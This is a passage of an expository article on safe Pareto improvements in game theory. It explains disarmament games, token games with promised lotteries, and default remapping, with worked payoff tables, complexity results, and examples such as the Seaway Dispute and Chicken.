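| **Row: Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defect dominates the other two actions, so by default each player gets 1. Suppose Row gives up Defect first. Column still does best by defecting, and Row's best reply is now Painful, which leaves each of them with 0.5. If Column then gives up Defect as well, Cooperate dominates Painful for both players and each gets 3. Neither gains by stopping early, because Row would get 1 if she never started and Column would get 0.5 if he refused to follow.

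The action Painful makes this possible, even though neither player ends up playing it. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, Row can only cooperate once she has given up Defect, so Column can keep Defect, play it and get 4. Row foresees this and never disarms. Players who can make conditional promises don't have this problem, because each can promise to give up Defect only if the other does too.

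More generally, Deng and Conitzer show that a sequence of surrenders can be part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at each step, the player whose turn it is cannot guarantee herself more by stopping and playing the remaining game than she will get at the end. The condition uses what she can guarantee because her opponent can threaten to punish her as severely as possible for stopping. Checking a proposed sequence is therefore easy, but deciding whether any such sequence leads to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with a limit of three surrenders. With a limit of two, it takes polynomial time.

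Players can achieve much more if they can also limit how often they use an action. Suppose each player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can lower a cap on her probability of defecting. Whoever expects to make the last cut has no reason to make it, so the player before her has no reason to cut either, and so on back to the first step. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by ending the disarmament at random, with a small probability after each step, so that nobody knows which cut will be the last. The players must also disarm gradually. If Row cut her cap from 1 to 1/5 at once, Column could stop, defect for certain, and expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4, more than the 3 he would get from full cooperation. If she cuts it to 1/2, he expects only 2.5 from stopping. With a 10% chance of ending after each step, halving the caps in turn gives both players a reason to continue.

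Deng and Conitzer suggest ways to make such caps credible. A player could arrange to be unable to take an action on cloudy days, which caps the action's probability at 70% if 30% of days are cloudy. A cap could also apply to a quantity instead of a probability, such as the share of a budget or an army that a player devotes to some purpose.

They prove a folk theorem for caps of this kind: players can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any feasible payoffs that exceed what each can guarantee herself before disarming. Players can sometimes do better by stopping short of full cooperation. For example, suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 12 instead of 4. If the players stop disarming when each can defect at most half the time, they expect 4 each, compared with 3 from always cooperating.

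In the first model, players can discard plans one at a time. A country that scraps a missile loses every plan that involves it, so *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) has players give up resources instead. In one example, each side has two weapons. Using weapon x gives the user 1 and the opponent −2, while using weapon y gives the user 0 and the opponent −2. If both sides use only x, each gets −1. They can reach 0 each if the first side scraps x, the second side then scraps both its weapons, and the first side then scraps y. Keeping y until the last step protects the first side, because it can use y to hold the second side to −1 if the second side keeps its weapons.

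Suppose each side has only an amount x of a resource. If they must scrap it all at once, neither can risk going first. If they can divide it, they can take turns halving what they have left, so that both approach 0 and neither gains by stopping on the way. Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for divisible resources with any number of players. The theorem also holds when players make only threats they would be willing to carry out, provided each player's target payoff exceeds what she can guarantee herself against such threats. When resources are indivisible, deciding whether the players can reach a given outcome is again NP-complete.

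Deng and Conitzer ask which outcomes disarmament can support in equilibrium, and leave it to the players to settle on a good one. They acknowledge that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms, but think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better one if they can identify it. An SPI, however, has to be safe without that expectation. In the game with Painful, Row's first surrender alone does not meet this standard, because both players get 0.5 instead of 1 if Column does not follow.

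The outcomes they can reach may also leave a player worse off than the default. In Chicken, the theorem for caps lets the drivers aim for 3 each, but a driver who would have dared while the other swerved would then get 2 less.

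## Token games: settling a dispute by a substitute game with promised consequences

Disarmament limits the players to the payoffs of the remaining actions, which are rarely the payoffs they need. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study a promise that lets players construct those payoffs. The players agree to settle their dispute through a substitute game, called a token game, in which each action is only an announcement. They also promise in advance what they will do in the real game after each possible combination of announcements. The token game matters only because of these promises, since the announcements by themselves don't affect anyone's payoff.

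Oesterheld and Conitzer had already used token games in their work on delegation, but they let the principals assign their delegates any payoffs for the results. In the newer scheme, a result is worth exactly what the promised behaviour is worth to the players, so they can play the token game themselves, with their own goals.

### The Seaway Dispute

Melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's established territory, but most of it used to be unclaimed ice. Each country can claim the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and it can assert its claim with its navy (N) or by a diplomatic announcement (A). Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the game these payoffs:

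| | Country 2: FA | Country 2: FN | Country 2: PA | Country 2: PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: FA** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Country 1: FN** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Country 1: PA** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Country 1: PN** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If both countries claim the same amount, the game resembles Chicken. A navy beats an announcement, two announcements lead to joint control, and two navies lead to war. War is worse if both have claimed the full seaway, since each then invades the other. If only one country claims the other's territory, international outrage lowers its payoff by 10 and raises the other country's by 10.

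PA strictly dominates both full claims. Against a full claim it yields 10, while FA and FN yield at most 8. Against a partial claim it yields at least 0, while FA and FN yield −10. Removing both countries' full claims leaves only the bottom-right quarter, where neither PA nor PN dominates the other.

Suppose each country expects to send its navy while the other backs down, which would give it a payoff of 5. As in Chicken, no agreement can give both countries what they expect, because their payoffs would have to total 10 and no outcome totals more than 7.

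Instead, each country writes "Token PA" or "Token PN" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. What they wrote determines a lottery over the cells of the original game, and the countries then carry out the actions the lottery selects. Game theorists call this kind of lottery a *correlated strategy profile* because one shared draw fixes everyone's actions.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Promised lottery |
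|---|---|---|---|
| PA/PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 1/5 PA/PA, 2/5 FN/FA, 2/5 FA/FN |
| PN/PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 FN/FA, 1/3 FA/FN |
| PA/PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 FN/FA, 2/3 FA/FN |
| PN/PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2 PA/PA, 1/2 PN/PN |

In the second row, for example, Country 1 expects 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5, and Country 2 expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2. In the first row, each country expects 1/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 8 + 2/5 × (−1) = 3.2.

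Every token payoff equals 0.6v + 2, where v is the corresponding default payoff. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the bottom-right quarter. In both games, a country is indifferent between its two actions when the other chooses the navy, or its token, with probability 3/13. If the countries play isomorphic games the same way, each default outcome leads to its own row of the table, and neither country is worse off in any row. An earlier workshop version of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper has −5.5 instead of −4. That must be an error, since an affine transformation that takes 5 to 5 and 0 to 2 has to take −10 to −4.

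The extra payoff comes from the full claims, because controlling the whole seaway is worth more than controlling parts of it. FN/FA and FA/FN therefore have the highest total payoff in the game. The countries would never reach these outcomes by default, because the country that submits to a full claim can do better by making a partial one.

### What the countries have to promise

The guarantee concerns expected payoffs, so a country may still end up worse off than it would have been by default. For example, a country that would have won the disputed part for certain, with a payoff of 5, now has a two-in-three chance of 8 and a one-in-three chance of −1. Payoffs in game theory already reflect attitudes to risk, so the country should value this gamble as much as a certain 5.

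The country that loses the draw also has a strong reason to break its word. Suppose the draw selects FN/FA, so Country 2 has to let Country 1's navy take the full seaway. Country 2 gets −1 if it complies but would get 10 by claiming only the disputed part, so a penalty must exceed 11 to remove the temptation. Sharing the draw also matters, because if each country ran its own lottery with the same odds, both would choose FN in two cases out of nine and lose 50 each.

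The promise in the last row is stranger, since it commits both countries to fight half the time after both have announced Token PN. No other lottery would avoid this, because the row must total −8 and the two wars are the only outcomes with a negative total payoff. But after seeing the announcements, both countries would rather abandon the contract and toss a coin between FN/FA and FA/FN, which is worth 3.5 to each.

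If they expected to do that, the scheme would no longer be safe. Token PN would yield 3.5 instead of 2 against Token PN, and 5 instead of 3.2 against Token PA, so it would dominate. Both countries would announce it and get 3.5, and a country that would have got 5 by default would lose 1.5. The contract therefore has to bind them even when both want to be released. An enforcer who acts only on complaints would not be enough, because neither country would complain.

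### When one agreement is enough

A token game with just one result is an ordinary agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that whenever a token game is a simple SPI, the players could instead agree directly on any one of its results. A simple token SPI therefore exists exactly when some available payoff is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome, and strictly better for someone than at least one of them.

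A lottery can give both countries a payoff that no single cell gives them both. Suppose winning the disputed part were worth 3 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. No cell of the Seaway Dispute would give both countries at least 3, but a coin toss between FN/FA and FA/FN would still give each of them 3.5, so they could simply agree to the coin toss.

The players can easily check whether such an agreement exists. Without lotteries, they look through the table for a cell that gives each player at least her best default payoff. With lotteries, they can solve a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the cells, and the constraints require each player's expected payoff to be at least her best default payoff. Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

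### Remapping payoffs

When no single agreement will work, the players need an isomorphism SPI. With tokens, they can create a game with the same shape as the reduced game by giving each player one token for each of her surviving actions. They then only have to find a suitable set of payoffs. This avoids the hard problem from the section on disarmament, where the players had to find part of the original game with that shape.

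Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe these payoffs with a *utility remapping function*, which assigns a new payoff vector (a list with one payoff per player) to each payoff vector in the reduced game. The function is valid if it meets these conditions:

- It applies a positive affine transformation, mᵢv + bᵢ, to each player's payoffs.
- No player's payoff falls in any outcome, and somebody's rises in at least one.
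- The players can produce every new payoff vector, either with a lottery over the original game's outcomes or, if they do not use lotteries, with a single outcome.

They prove that a game has an isomorphism token SPI exactly when it has a valid remapping function. If the players have a token SPI, they can read the function off its payoffs. If they have the function, they can label the tokens after the surviving actions and attach the new payoffs. Two outcomes with the same payoffs need only one entry, whichever actions led to them.

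### The fixed-point argument

Many games have no valid remapping, and a single payoff is often enough to show why. A payoff vector is *Pareto-optimal* if no available lottery gives one player more without giving another less. A remapping may not lower anyone's payoff, so it must leave a Pareto-optimal vector unchanged. Each player's payoff in that vector is then a fixed point of her transformation, meaning a number that the transformation does not change.

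A fixed point is a value of v for which mv + b equals v. If there are two fixed points, then m is 1 and b is 0, so the transformation is the identity, which changes nothing. A single fixed point also forces the identity if it lies strictly between a player's lowest and highest default payoffs, because an m above 1 would lower every payoff below the fixed point and an m below 1 would lower every payoff above it.

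Two different Pareto-optimal vectors in a two-player game always differ for both players. If one player got the same from both, the vector that was better for the other player would be an improvement. Two such vectors therefore give each player two fixed points, and no isomorphism SPI exists. These observations lead to Sauerberg and Oesterheld's full characterisation for two-player games with lotteries:

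| Pareto-optimal payoff vectors in the reduced game | Is there an isomorphism token SPI? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Seaway Dispute |
| One, which is the highest or lowest payoff for each player | Yes | Stag Hunt |
| One, which is the highest or lowest for only one player | Only if all her other payoffs can rise while the other player's stay fixed | Hawk-Dove-Crazy: no |
| One, which is neither highest nor lowest for either player | No | Chicken with a smaller prize |
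| Two or more | No | Chicken |

The table assumes that the reduced game contains at least two different payoff vectors. If it contains only one, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players only need to know whether they can improve on it.

**No Pareto-optimal vector.** In the Seaway Dispute, the default payoffs total 4, 5 or −20, and all four outcomes leave room for improvement. The proof moves every payoff a small fraction of the way towards that player's highest payoff in the full game, which here is 10 for both countries. Moving a tenth of the way turns a payoff v into 0.9v + 1. The payoffs 5 and 0 become 5.5 and 1, joint control becomes 2.8 each, and war becomes −8 each. The countries could move the payoffs up to two-fifteenths of the way before the winner's and loser's payoffs totaled more than 7. In other games the limit may be much smaller, but it is never zero, because a payoff vector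 that is not Pareto-optimal can always move some distance in this direction.

**One, at an extreme for both players.** In the Stag Hunt from the section on disarmament, hunting the stag together gives each hunter their best payoff, 4. The hunters can move every other payoff towards 4.

The vector may instead be best for one player and worst for the other. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. If they match, Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 0. If they do not, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets 3. Some dominated actions lead to an outcome worth 2 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2, and no outcome improves on 4 and 0. The players can promise to carry out the outcome worth 2 and 3 whenever their tokens differ. Only Player 1 gains from this promise. Each of Player 1's original payoffs v becomes 0.5v + 2 and Player 2's payoffs stay the same, so both players have the same incentives to match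 or avoid matching as before.

**If the reduced game has one Pareto-optimal outcome, at an extreme for only one player**, the other player's transformation must be the identity, so only the first player can gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example called Hawk-Dove-Crazy in their follow-up paper. In its reduced game, which works roughly like rock, paper, scissors, one Pareto-optimal outcome gives Player 1 her highest payoff of 6 and Player 2 an intermediate payoff of 2. Player 2's payoffs therefore cannot change, and all of Player 1's payoffs below 6 must rise. But another outcome gives them 4 and 0 respectively, and every lottery that gives Player 1 more than 4 also gives Player 2 more than 0. Player 2's extra gain is an obstacle because, if he gained only there, his payoffs would no longer have the same structure and he might play differently. The game therefore has no token SPI unless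 the players can also promise to destroy some payoff.

**One outcome is Pareto-optimal, and it is neither player's best or worst.** Take Chicken, but suppose a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 4, and the one who swerves gets 0. Both still get 3 if they swerve and −9 if they crash. Suppose also that dominated actions lead to outcomes worth (5, 1) and (1, 5), and that no outcome totals more than 6. Swerve/Swerve is then Pareto-optimal, and 3 lies between each driver's highest and lowest payoffs. The other three outcomes could each be improved for both drivers, yet there is no token SPI. For example, to raise 4 to 4.5 while keeping 3 fixed, the drivers would need to replace each payoff v with 1.5v − 1.5, which lowers 0 to −1.5.

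**Two or more.** In ordinary Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash. This is the highest total available, so all three outcomes are Pareto-optimal. The payoffs 5, 3 and 1 are fixed points for both drivers. The crash payoff must then stay at −9 as well, even though both drivers would like to replace it.

If the drivers promised to swerve whenever both announce Token Dare but left the other outcomes unchanged, they would remove the danger of a crash, which gave each driver a reason to swerve. Token Dare would then dominate Token Swerve, just as an unarmed demand dominates in the Demand Game without the false payoff. Both drivers would announce Token Dare and get 3, so a driver who would otherwise have got 5 would lose 2.

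More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that a game without dominated actions has token SPIs only if it also allows a simple one. With two players, this follows from considering each player's favourite outcome, with ties broken in the other player's favour. Both favourites are Pareto-optimal, and both belong to the reduced game because no actions have been removed. If their payoffs differ, they are the two fixed points that rule out an isomorphism SPI. If their payoffs are the same, the players share a favourite and can agree on it. Token games, like delegates' instructions, therefore need dominated actions as a source of gains.

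### Finding a token SPI

The characterisation in the table covers two players. For any number of players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find token SPIs with a linear program. Its unknowns are each player's mᵢ and bᵢ, and a separate lottery for each payoff vector in the reduced game. The constraints require that nobody's payoff falls and that each lottery yields exactly the transformed payoffs. The program maximises the sum of the players' gains over these vectors. The Seaway Dispute has four payoff vectors and 16 cells, so the program has 64 probabilities and four other unknowns. The program's size is at most roughly the square of the number of cells, so the search takes polynomial time.

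A valid transformation needs m to be greater than zero, but a linear program can only require m to be at least zero. It might therefore return a solution in which all of a player's payoffs become equal, so that she no longer cares which token she announces. The players can repair such a solution by mixing it with the identity, for example by moving each payoff only 99% of the way to its new value. This makes every multiplier positive and keeps 99% of any gain from the original solution. An SPI therefore exists exactly when the program's maximum is above zero.

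The players can also use a linear program to look for the best SPI, provided their objective is a weighted sum of payoffs. The objective could be one player's expected payoff or the sum of everyone's, even if each player calculates hers from her own beliefs. It generally can't be Nash social welfare, because that multiplies the players' payoffs.

The answer depends on what the players expect. Suppose the two countries in the Seaway Dispute want to use the same transformation for both of them. These are two of their options:

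| Default outcome | Default payoffs | 0.6v + 2 | 1.08v + 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA/PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 2.96, 2.96 |
| PN/PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6.2, 0.8 |
| PA/PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.8, 6.2 |
| PN/PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

The transformation 0.6v + 2 softens war as much as possible. Softening it further would require a smaller multiplier, and the countries would then have to raise b to keep the winner's payoff from falling below 5, which would bring the total of the winner's and loser's payoffs above 7. The transformation 1.08v + 0.8 leaves the war payoffs unchanged but gives the winner as much as possible. If each country is sure it will win, both prefer the second transformation, although at least one of them is wrong. If they mainly fear war, both prefer the first.

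Sometimes there is no best SPI. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters can move every payoff 90% of the way to 4, or 99%, or 99.9%. Each step raises the expected total as long as they give some chance to an outcome other than the joint stag hunt. But moving the payoffs all the way would make every token result worth 4, and the game would no longer be isomorphic to the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method detects these cases and returns the value that the SPIs approach but cannot reach, along with a family of SPIs that gets arbitrarily close to it.

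With two players, a multiplier of zero does no practical harm. Suppose the best solution gives Player 1 the same payoff in every result, which must be at least as high as her best default payoff. The token result that replaces Player 2's best default outcome gives him at least as much as that outcome did, and no other result gives him more. The players can therefore agree on this result outright, and neither does worse than in the solution they could only approach. In the Stag Hunt, they would agree to hunt the stag together.

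### Token games without lotteries

The players may not want to risk a seaway on a random draw. In a *pure* token game, each combination of announcements leads to one specific outcome of the original game, so the players receive their token payoffs exactly. This is much more restrictive, because the token payoffs must already appear in the original game's payoff table.

The Seaway Dispute has no pure token SPI. Without lotteries, no outcome improves on PN/PA, which gives the countries 5 and 0. FN/FA gives Country 1 more but leaves Country 2 with −1. The same is true of PA/PN with the countries reversed. Both 0 and 5 are therefore fixed points for each country, and the only possible remapping is the identity. A simple SPI would need a cell worth at least 5 to both countries, and there is none.

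The temptation game from the section on disarmament does have one, even with the printed payoffs, which allow no disarmament SPI. The players can promise the same replacement for both of the outcomes in which they fail to coordinate:

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Promised outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1/C1 | 4, 2 | R1/F1 | 5, 3 |
| T1/C2 | 1, 1 | R2/F1 | 2, 2 |
| T2/C1 | 1, 1 | R2/F1 | 2, 2 |
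| T2/C2 | 2, 4 | R2/F2 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain exactly 1 in every row, so the token game is an SPI. The players never use the outcome R1/F2, which made the disarmament fail. After a disarmament, the players can still combine R1 and F2, but a token game lets them choose the consequence of each combination of actions separately.

Whenever a disarmament SPI exists, a pure token SPI also exists, because the players can assign the outcomes that would remain after disarmament to tokens. So the Seaway Dispute has no disarmament SPI either. One player can sometimes disarm alone, but a token game needs every player to take part. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not consider a one-sided token game, since it makes little sense to base a promise on announcements that the other player never makes.

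### Searching for pure token SPIs

A linear program cannot find pure token SPIs, because the new payoffs have to match specific cells. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use the fact that two points determine a line. They pick a few default payoff vectors that together contain two different payoffs for each player, then try every way of assigning these vectors to outcomes of the full game. Each assignment fixes m and b for every player, so they only have to check that nobody loses, somebody gains, and the other transformed vectors also appear in the table.

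In the temptation game, we only need to start with the default vectors (4, 2) and (1, 1). The full game has nine different payoff vectors, so there are 81 ways to assign these two. Sending (4, 2) to (5, 3) and (1, 1) to (2, 2) gives v + 1 for both players. The third default vector, (2, 4), must then go to (3, 5), which is in the table. None of the other 80 assignments leads to an SPI.

With n players, the method needs at most n + 1 starting vectors. If the game has |A| outcomes, there are at most |A|ⁿ⁺¹ assignments, and the search takes on the order of |A|ⁿ⁺³ steps. The running time is therefore polynomial for any fixed number of players. For example, two players with ten actions each have 100 outcomes and at most a million assignments to try. The search finds every pure isomorphism SPI, so the players can compare them by any objective that is easy to calculate, including Nash social welfare.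 If any exist, one of them is best, because there are finitely many.

The search grows quickly as players are added. If every player has at least two actions, a game with n players has at least 2ⁿ outcomes, so n is at most the base-2 logarithm of |A|. The running time is then *quasipolynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size but much more slowly than an exponential. This can still be far too slow, since ten players with two actions each have only 1,024 outcomes, but the bound on the number of assignments is about 10³³.

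Sauerberg and Oesterheld regard even this running time as partly an artefact of the large size of payoff tables. To remove that effect, they study a problem without a table, whose input is a list of default payoff vectors and a list of permitted new ones. They prove that deciding whether a valid remapping exists is NP-complete for this problem.

The proof uses *3-colouring*, a standard NP-complete problem in which each node of a network must be given one of three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Each node becomes a player, and the network needs at least five nodes. For every pair of players, there is a default vector that gives 1 to those two and 0 to everyone else. Each permitted new vector gives each of two players 1, 2 or 3, and everyone else 0.5. If those two players' nodes are linked, vectors that give them both the same number are not permitted.

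Each default vector can only stay where it is or move to a new vector for the same pair, because any other new vector would lower some player's 1 to 0.5. If one default vector stays, 0 must stay 0 for every player outside its pair. There are at least three such players, so no other default vector can move without raising 0 to 0.5 for at least one of them. In an SPI, therefore, every default vector moves and each player's 0 becomes 0.5. A player's transformation then depends only on whether her 1 becomes 1, 2 or 3, and that number is her node's colour. Linked players cannot have the same number, so a valid remapping exists exactly when the network has a 3-colouring.

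Sauerberg and Oesterheld conclude that finding pure token SPIs is also NP-hard for games written in a compact form, such as a list that leaves out every outcome in which all payoffs are zero. The conclusion holds for formats that can state a payoff once, as a rule covering every case where it applies, but not for this list. If one action strictly dominates another, their payoffs differ against every combination of the other players' actions, so at least one of the two is non-zero each time. With n players, the list therefore has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries. In the game they construct for the proof, a player who alone chooses a dominated action gets −10 whatever the others do, and the list needs a separate entry for each of those cases.

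## Promising to act on what one would have done anyway

Chicken has no token SPI because the drivers choose their tokens knowing what each result leads to, so softening the crash makes Token Dare more attractive. They would not have this problem if each driver's choice were already settled and the drivers could prove what it was. They could then promise to swerve if both would have dared, and otherwise to do what they would have done anyway.

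Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this kind of promise *default remapping*. A player's default is the action she would choose in the original game if nobody made commitments. She promises to play whatever action a stated function, Ψ₁, assigns to her default. If all the players take part, a single function Ψ assigns a new outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each default outcome.

Onlookers can check such a promise only if they can find out the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and give two cases where it could hold. A player might intend to copy the strategy of a public figure, or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. If this intention is common knowledge, she can promise to play a function of what the figure does or the paper recommends. Anyone can then look up the default and compare it with her move.

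### When one player remaps alone

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the one-sided case with the temptation game from the section on disarmament, using its printed payoffs. By default, Player 1 gives in to temptation (T1 or T2) and Player 2 protects himself (C1 or C2). Player 1 now promises to play R1 if she would have played T1, and R2 if she would have played T2. Player 2 responds by dropping his protection:

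| Default outcome | New outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1/C1 | R1/F1 | 4 → 5 | 2 → 3 |
| T1/C2 | R1/F2 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| T2/C1 | R2/F1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| T2/C2 | R2/F2 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 |

When Player 1 only gave up T1 and T2, the old and new games were not isomorphic, because her payoff of 1 became 3 in the second row of the table and 2 in the third. Here that mismatch does not matter, because her default and her promise together determine her move, regardless of her payoffs.

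Player 2 still has to choose, so the promise has to preserve his incentives. It does this by raising each of his payoffs by exactly 1. If he thinks Player 1's default is T1 with probability p, then in the original game he expects 1 + p from C1 and 4 − 3p from C2, so he prefers C1 when p is above 3/4. Under the promise, he expects 2 + p from F1 and 5 − 3p from F2, so he prefers F1 when p is above 3/4. He therefore has reason to choose F1 exactly when he would have chosen C1.

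To turn this into a proof, Sauerberg and Oesterheld need three assumptions about play under a one-sided remapping. First, one may remove the actions that Player 1's function never selects, which here are T1 and T2. Second, the other players still avoid strictly dominated actions, so Player 2 gives up C1 and C2 once T1 and T2 are gone. Third, if the remaining actions match the default ones in the other players' payoffs, those players respond to the remapped default as they would have responded to the default itself. The second assumption does not apply to Player 1. Both T actions still dominate both R actions for her, but she has promised not to act on that.

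A one-sided remapping SPI can take two forms, which resemble the simple and isomorphism SPIs from the background section. In the first, Player 1 promises the same action whatever her default was, and every outcome that can follow is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome. An example is one hunter's promise in the Stag Hunt, from the section on disarmament. Nobody needs to know Player 1's default to check such a promise.

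The second form covers the temptation game. It requires a mapping from the default actions to the new ones that preserves the structure of the other players' payoffs. Player 1's part of the mapping does not have to be one-to-one. If two of her default actions always give the other players the same payoffs, she can map both to the same new action. The delegation scheme failed in the Demand Game because of a duplicate action of this kind, since the scheme needed a separate counterpart for each of Alice's surviving actions.

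### Ties that the promise cannot break

In the SPIs of the earlier sections, two games could be isomorphic in several ways, but if one isomorphism improved on the old game, they all did. This no longer holds when the match ignores Player 1's payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which Player 1 would play A or B by default, and Player 2 would play X, Y or Z:

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
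|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | −3, −3 |

The full game also contains dominated actions. Player 1 can promise to play a instead of A and b instead of B, and Player 2 then switches to x, y or z:

| | Player 2: x | Player 2: y | Player 2: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: b** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | −3, −3 |

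If Player 2 replaces each action with its lower-case version, nobody is worse off, and Player 1 gains 1 at B/X and B/Y. But X and Y always give Player 2 the same payoff as each other, and so do x and y. Suppose he would have broken the tie in Player 1's favour by choosing Y, but under the promise he chooses x. If Player 1's default is B, she then gets 2 instead of 3. The assumptions allow this, so the promise is not an SPI. A one-sided remapping of this form is safe only if every match between original and replacement actions that fits the other players' payoffs leaves everyone at least as well off.

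Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that a slight change to Player 1's payoffs in the second table would break the correspondence needed to claim that Player 2 ought to treat the two ties alike. If Player 1 sent a delegate with altered payoffs, she could still specify that the choice between x and y should count for the delegate as the choice between X and Y did, which she could not do by remapping her own actions.

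Sauerberg and Oesterheld also claim that Player 1 could achieve an SPI in this game by giving up A and B, because her own payoffs would then still affect play. Their printed payoffs do not support this, because Player 1's −3 and 0 stay the same while her 1 becomes 2, and no positive affine transformation can do that. The claim becomes true if we change her −3s in the second table to −2 and her 0 to 1. Each of her payoffs then rises by 1, the games are isomorphic, and the only matching that fits both players' payoffs pairs X with x and Y with y. Giving up A and B is then an SPI, but the remapping still fails because of the tie.

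### Searching for a one-sided promise

In the temptation game, Player 1 has two surviving actions and can send each to any of her four actions, which gives 16 possible promises. Checking them by hand shows that the promise above is the only SPI among them. The number of possible promises grows quickly with the number of actions. A player with 20 actions, 10 of which survive the removal of dominated ones, has about 10 trillion.

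Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether Player 1 has a one-sided remapping SPI is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even in two-player games. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the larger of two networks contains a copy of the smaller. In their game, each player by default names a node of the smaller network. Both get 1 if the two nodes are linked, 0 if they are not, and 1.5 if they name the same node. If Player 1 resists temptation, both players instead name nodes of the larger network, for similar payoffs plus a small bonus.

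Player 1's promise has to map each node of the smaller network to a node of the larger one. To preserve Player 2's incentives, it must map linked nodes to linked nodes and unlinked nodes to unlinked nodes. The payoff of 1.5 makes both players' actions follow the same copy. Player 1 therefore has an SPI exactly when the larger network contains the smaller one.

The problem may be harder than the NP-complete ones. One suitable pairing of actions is enough to confirm that a disarmament is an SPI. For a one-sided remapping, a promise and one pairing under which everyone gains are not enough, because somebody might lose under another pairing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave open whether a "yes" answer always has a quickly checkable proof. It does if the other players' payoffs in the reduced game contain no symmetries, because then there is only one pairing to check.

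### When everyone's default is known

If all the players can reveal their defaults and promise to act on them, the default outcome and the function Ψ together determine what happens. Nobody has to predict how anyone will respond, or make the second assumption, that players play isomorphic games alike. A remapping SPI exists exactly when some available outcome or lottery is a strict Pareto improvement on at least one outcome of the reduced game. The players can then replace the outcome it improves on and leave the others unchanged.

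In Chicken, the players can replace the crash with Swerve/Swerve, so that each gets 3 instead of −9. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal and have to stay as they are. In a token game, keeping those three outcomes fixed also fixed the payoff from a crash. A remapping does not have to transform all of a player's payoffs by the same m and b, so keeping some outcomes fixed does not restrict the others.

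The same freedom helps in the Seaway Dispute. There, even the token game that softened war the most left each country with −4 after two naval claims, and obliged them to fight half the time. With known defaults, the countries could use lotteries over FN/FA and FA/FN in every case:

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token game, 0.6v + 2 | A possible default remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA/PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.5, 3.5 |
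| PN/PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6, 1 |
| PA/PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |
| PN/PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 3.5, 3.5 |

To get 6 and 1, for example, they choose FN/FA with probability 7/9 and FA/FN with probability 2/9. They never have to fight.

The replacement can also preserve some of what the conflict would have decided. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives the example of two parties who would by default go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

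Finding a remapping for all players is easy. If they use only single outcomes, then for each default outcome they search the payoff table for a cell that is at least as good for everyone. In the Seaway Dispute this means comparing four default outcomes with 16 cells. The players can replace war with joint control, which gives each of them a payoff of 2, although the game has no pure token SPI. If they want to maximise a weighted sum of payoffs, they can choose the best permitted cell for each default outcome separately, since one choice does not restrict another.

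With lotteries, they can use a linear program whose unknowns are the probability of each cell after each default outcome (16 unknowns in Chicken). The program requires that no player's expected payoff falls, and maximises the total gain over all players and default outcomes. An SPI exists exactly when this maximum is positive. In Chicken it is 24, all from replacing the crash. A similar program finds, in polynomial time, the best remapping for any weighted sum of payoffs. When there is no best one, it finds remappings that come arbitrarily close to the limit, as with tokens.

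Oesterheld and Conitzer had obtained the same range of SPIs in their work on delegation, but their scheme let players remap the default outcome of any game they liked. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that remapping the default outcome of the game at hand is enough.

### Choosing a default that will be remapped

All of this assumes that the default is what the player would have done if no remapping existed. But a remapping changes the consequences of the default, and a player who foresees the change may choose differently. The calculations that follow are our own, not from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper.

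Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree to replace a crash with 3 each, and then choose their "defaults" knowing this. They now face these payoffs:

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

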